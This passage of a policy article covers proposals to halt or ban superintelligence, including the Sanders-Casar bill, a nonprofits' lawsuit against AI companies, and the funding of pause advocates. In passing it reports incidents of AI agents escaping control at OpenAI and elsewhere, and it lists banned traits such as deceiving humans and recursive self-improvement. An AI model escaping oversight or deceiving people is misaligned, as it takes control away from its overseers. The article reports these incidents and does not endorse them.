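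In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. Supporters ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Its demand went further than a six-month pause, but the statement was in one way easier to sign, because it let developers keep training larger models that fell short of superintelligence.

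Senator Bernie Sanders turned these appeals into legislation. In March he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), whose findings cite both the letter and the statement. Six months later he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No leading developer agreed |
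| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Not binding |
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Construction of AI data centres | Until Congress passes an AI safety law | Referred to a Senate committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI | Permanently for superintelligence | Introduced |
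| Nonprofits' lawsuit, November 2026 | New models from five companies | For the court to decide | No ruling by 13 November |

### What the bill would prohibit

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get the department's approval before a public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This licensing system is similar to the one Sam Altman requested in 2023, though he did not request a ban. People who broke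 the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

The most far-reaching clause concerns "precursor" traits, meaning abilities that could lead to superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, says the bill lists six of them and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, help design weapons of mass destruction, and deceive humans. Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, since the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research and hack into computers. If that reading is right, the "temporary" pause would never end for current frontier models unless their developers could remove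 the forbidden traits.

The bill, S. 5493, has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. If it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar wants the next Congress to consider a "skinny bill" that bans only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it.

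A ban has reached the bill stage, but any senator can introduce a bill on any subject. SB 1047 got further, passing both houses of California's legislature before the governor vetoed it.

### The Future of Life Institute's fortune

The idea of a ban has rich backers. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015 (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). Open Philanthropy joined the resulting grant programme, and by that July 37 research groups had shared about $7 million (Fortune, 2015). The money funded research on making AI safe, not campaigns to stop it.

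The institute became wealthy through a gift of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. In 2021 its creators sent half of the supply to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, to help promote it, and he gave a large part of those tokens to the institute. InfluenceWatch, a site run by a conservative think tank, values the gift at $665.8 million. Buterin has said that the institute sold the tokens for around $500 million, when he had expected it to get no more than $10–25 million (BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*). Even $500 million is well above the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by the end of 2024.

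Buterin's gift can fund the Future of Life Institute for years. In 2023 the institute took in only $624,714, nearly all of it from one person, and the gift covered most of the shortfall between income and spending. The institute's *Finances* describes the gift as unconditional and states that the institute takes no donations from Big Tech.

Vitalik Buterin, a donor to the Future of Life Institute, said in March 2026 that he was no longer closely aligned with the institute, which had moved from a wide range of existential risks to political campaigning on AI. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* adds that he fears such campaigns could produce authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash. The institute also proposed a ban that would cover Musk's company, despite his early gift. Spending a donor's money on a cause he distrusts is strong evidence against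 funder influence. But few grantees could do this, because most have to ask for money again the following year.

### MIRI, PauseAI and the largest safety funder

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and PauseAI have far less money. In late 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. Coefficient Giving has awarded more than 25 times that amount to a single new organisation. PauseAI US is smaller still and has a handful of staff. In March 2026 its director, Holly Elmore, and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's office. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

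Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, supported MIRI when MIRI was mainly a mathematical research group, before it turned to campaigning for a halt in 2024. When Open Philanthropy explained a $500,000 grant in 2016, it said it had strong reservations about MIRI's research, though it granted MIRI $7.7 million in 2020. It expressed those reservations five years before Anthropic existed, so they can't have been an excuse to protect Anthropic's shares.

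Elmore's charge that Coefficient rejected PauseAI for Anthropic's sake is harder to judge, because some people in AI safety have other reasons to avoid protest. According to Transformer, the field long preferred private access to officials over public campaigns. Anton Leicht, a commentator it interviewed, worries that a popular movement would end up campaigning about data centres and child safety rather than extinction, and would damage experts' credibility.

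Protest can also embarrass a donor. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. A man arrested in April 2026 over a firebomb attack on Altman's house had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack, but a cautious foundation might avoid funding protest groups solely because of the risk of embarrassment.

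Coefficient still has a serious conflict of interest here. A successful ban would destroy much of Anthropic's value, and with it a large part of the money that Stan expects to pay for the next wave of safety grants. Coefficient may have had good reasons for declining, but outsiders can't easily check.

### How the reception changed

Few people in power took a halt seriously in 2023. On 30 March, people laughed when a reporter asked the White House press secretary about a TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built an overly powerful AI under present conditions. In July, Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing that he didn't expect a pause, and in October, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that the campaigners had no coherent policy.

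The letter also had critics on both sides of the safety field. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short, while Timnit Gebru and her co-authors objected that the letter distracted people from harms AI was already causing.

By 2026 some company employees were publicly supporting a halt. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders bill, as did Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who stressed that he wasn't speaking for his employer. Both men could lose their jobs under a ban, so their support is more convincing than their employers' statements. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and in February Dario Amodei said something similar about other countries. An executive who doubts that China will ever agree risks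 nothing by making such an offer. Sanders's office quoted both executives in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

Some people who worry about AI still think the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a critic of the AI industry who signed the 2023 letter, opposes a permanent ban in one country, though he could accept a pause of several years. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors in September but wanted a "more measured approach". Seven weeks later it went to court to stop the companies from developing new models.

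President Trump hasn't come round. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

The Alliance and three other nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state's attorney general also cited when he sued OpenAI four days later. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits list five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. The nonprofits also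 say they have had to divert resources from other work, which would help show that the companies have harmed them.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning, in a filing made two days earlier ahead of its stock market listing, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. Anthropic's opponents are using the company's own warnings to try to shut down its main business, although critics such as Bass say that alarm about AI serves Anthropic's interests.

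The suit will probably struggle. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are wary of cases that try to prevent an AI disaster. The attorney general's case is narrower, because he is suing one company, largely over past incidents. A judge may well think that stopping an entire industry's most advanced work is a job for Congress.

### Why the idea rose

Public opinion doesn't explain the timing of the idea's rise, because most Americans polled in 2023 already supported a pause. In April of that year, the polling firm YouGov told Americans about the open letter and asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", which about 69 percent supported. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should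 ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted fast, unregulated development.

Both polls probably overstate support for a ban. YouGov mentioned the technology leaders who wanted a pause but not the ones who opposed it, and the institute's 64 percent combines people who would wait with people who would never go ahead. But if most Americans already favoured a pause in 2023, their opinion can't explain why the bill came three years later. They may not have cared much about a pause. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group.

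AI incidents fit the dates better. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on 3 September, the sponsors cite OpenAI's escaped agents and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. They also quote the companies' own promises to stop if their technology became unsafe, including the one Anthropic dropped in February. The sponsors were therefore using company safety policies, which some supporters of those policies had offered as an alternative to a pause, to argue for one.

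Rapid AI progress also mattered. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was speeding up the research. A day later Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). If he was responding to the estimate, METR's work helped a proposal that would reduce the number of new models METR could test.

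Sanders wanted to slow AI down before he met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and had already called for a moratorium on data centres. He has attacked concentrated wealth for decades, and his case for the ban is partly about "Big Tech oligarchs". There were also votes to win. Casar had urged Democrats to become "AI populists", according to *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026), and possible 2028 presidential candidates were hurrying to publish AI plans.

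Donors' money explains the timing less well. The Future of Life Institute had been rich since 2021, five years before the bill. Its money helped pay for the letter, the statement and the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference where Sanders spoke on 15 September, 12 days after he announced the bill. The institute probably gave him useful arguments and a list of respectable names, but people listened to him because of the incidents. Without the institute, he might have proposed something closer to his data centre bill.

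### Objections to a ban

A ban on abilities is hard to enforce because a developer often can't tell what a model can do until after training and testing it, and by then the developer may already have committed a crime. The bill punishes recklessness as well as intent, so ignorance would not always be a defence. The ban on possession could also apply to people who have downloaded a powerful open model. Supporters can answer that the largest training runs still need huge data centres, which inspectors can find. Inspections would work best for the next few frontier models and less well as the same abilities become cheaper to develop.

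The second objection is that China would carry on developing the technology. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Sanders's bill would make a worldwide ban the aim of American foreign policy. But Reagan's treaty bound both countries at once, whereas this bill would stop American companies before China had agreed to anything. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. He also said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments, which is a good argument for regulation but doesn't answer the objection about China. A better reply is that if Trump is right that the United States leads China "by a lot", the country could pause for some months without losing its lead, though it could not pause permanently.

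Critics also point to the benefits a ban would give up. The think tank ITIF (2026), whose donors include technology companies, says more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. But the models that help with medicine are often the same general-purpose models that help with AI research, which is one of the traits the bill forbids. His narrower bill would have the same problem unless it regulated how people use models as well as what the models can do.

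### Public ownership

Public ownership would also be very unwelcome to the companies. In June 2026 Sanders proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares. The tax would take half the equity of every firm with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue, according to Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants*. Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay out 5 percent a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. An independent commission would run the fund.

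Critics quoted by The Center Square called the idea "nutty" and predicted that AI companies would move abroad. The proposal is also in tension with Sanders's other bill. A ban would presumably wipe out much of the $7 trillion, so a public that relied on the dividend would have a reason to oppose it. Coefficient's Anthropic money gives it a similar reason to oppose a ban.

The wealth fund and the ban have each become a bill that Congress hasn't passed, though the wealth fund had no donor like Buterin. Since the same senator sponsored both, this may show only that a determined politician can turn an idea into a bill without a funded movement.

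A milder kind of public ownership has made more progress. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. One of the law's sponsors, Economic Security California Action, has ties to Chris Hughes, so this version did have a wealthy backer. It would also let the companies keep their shares and data centres.
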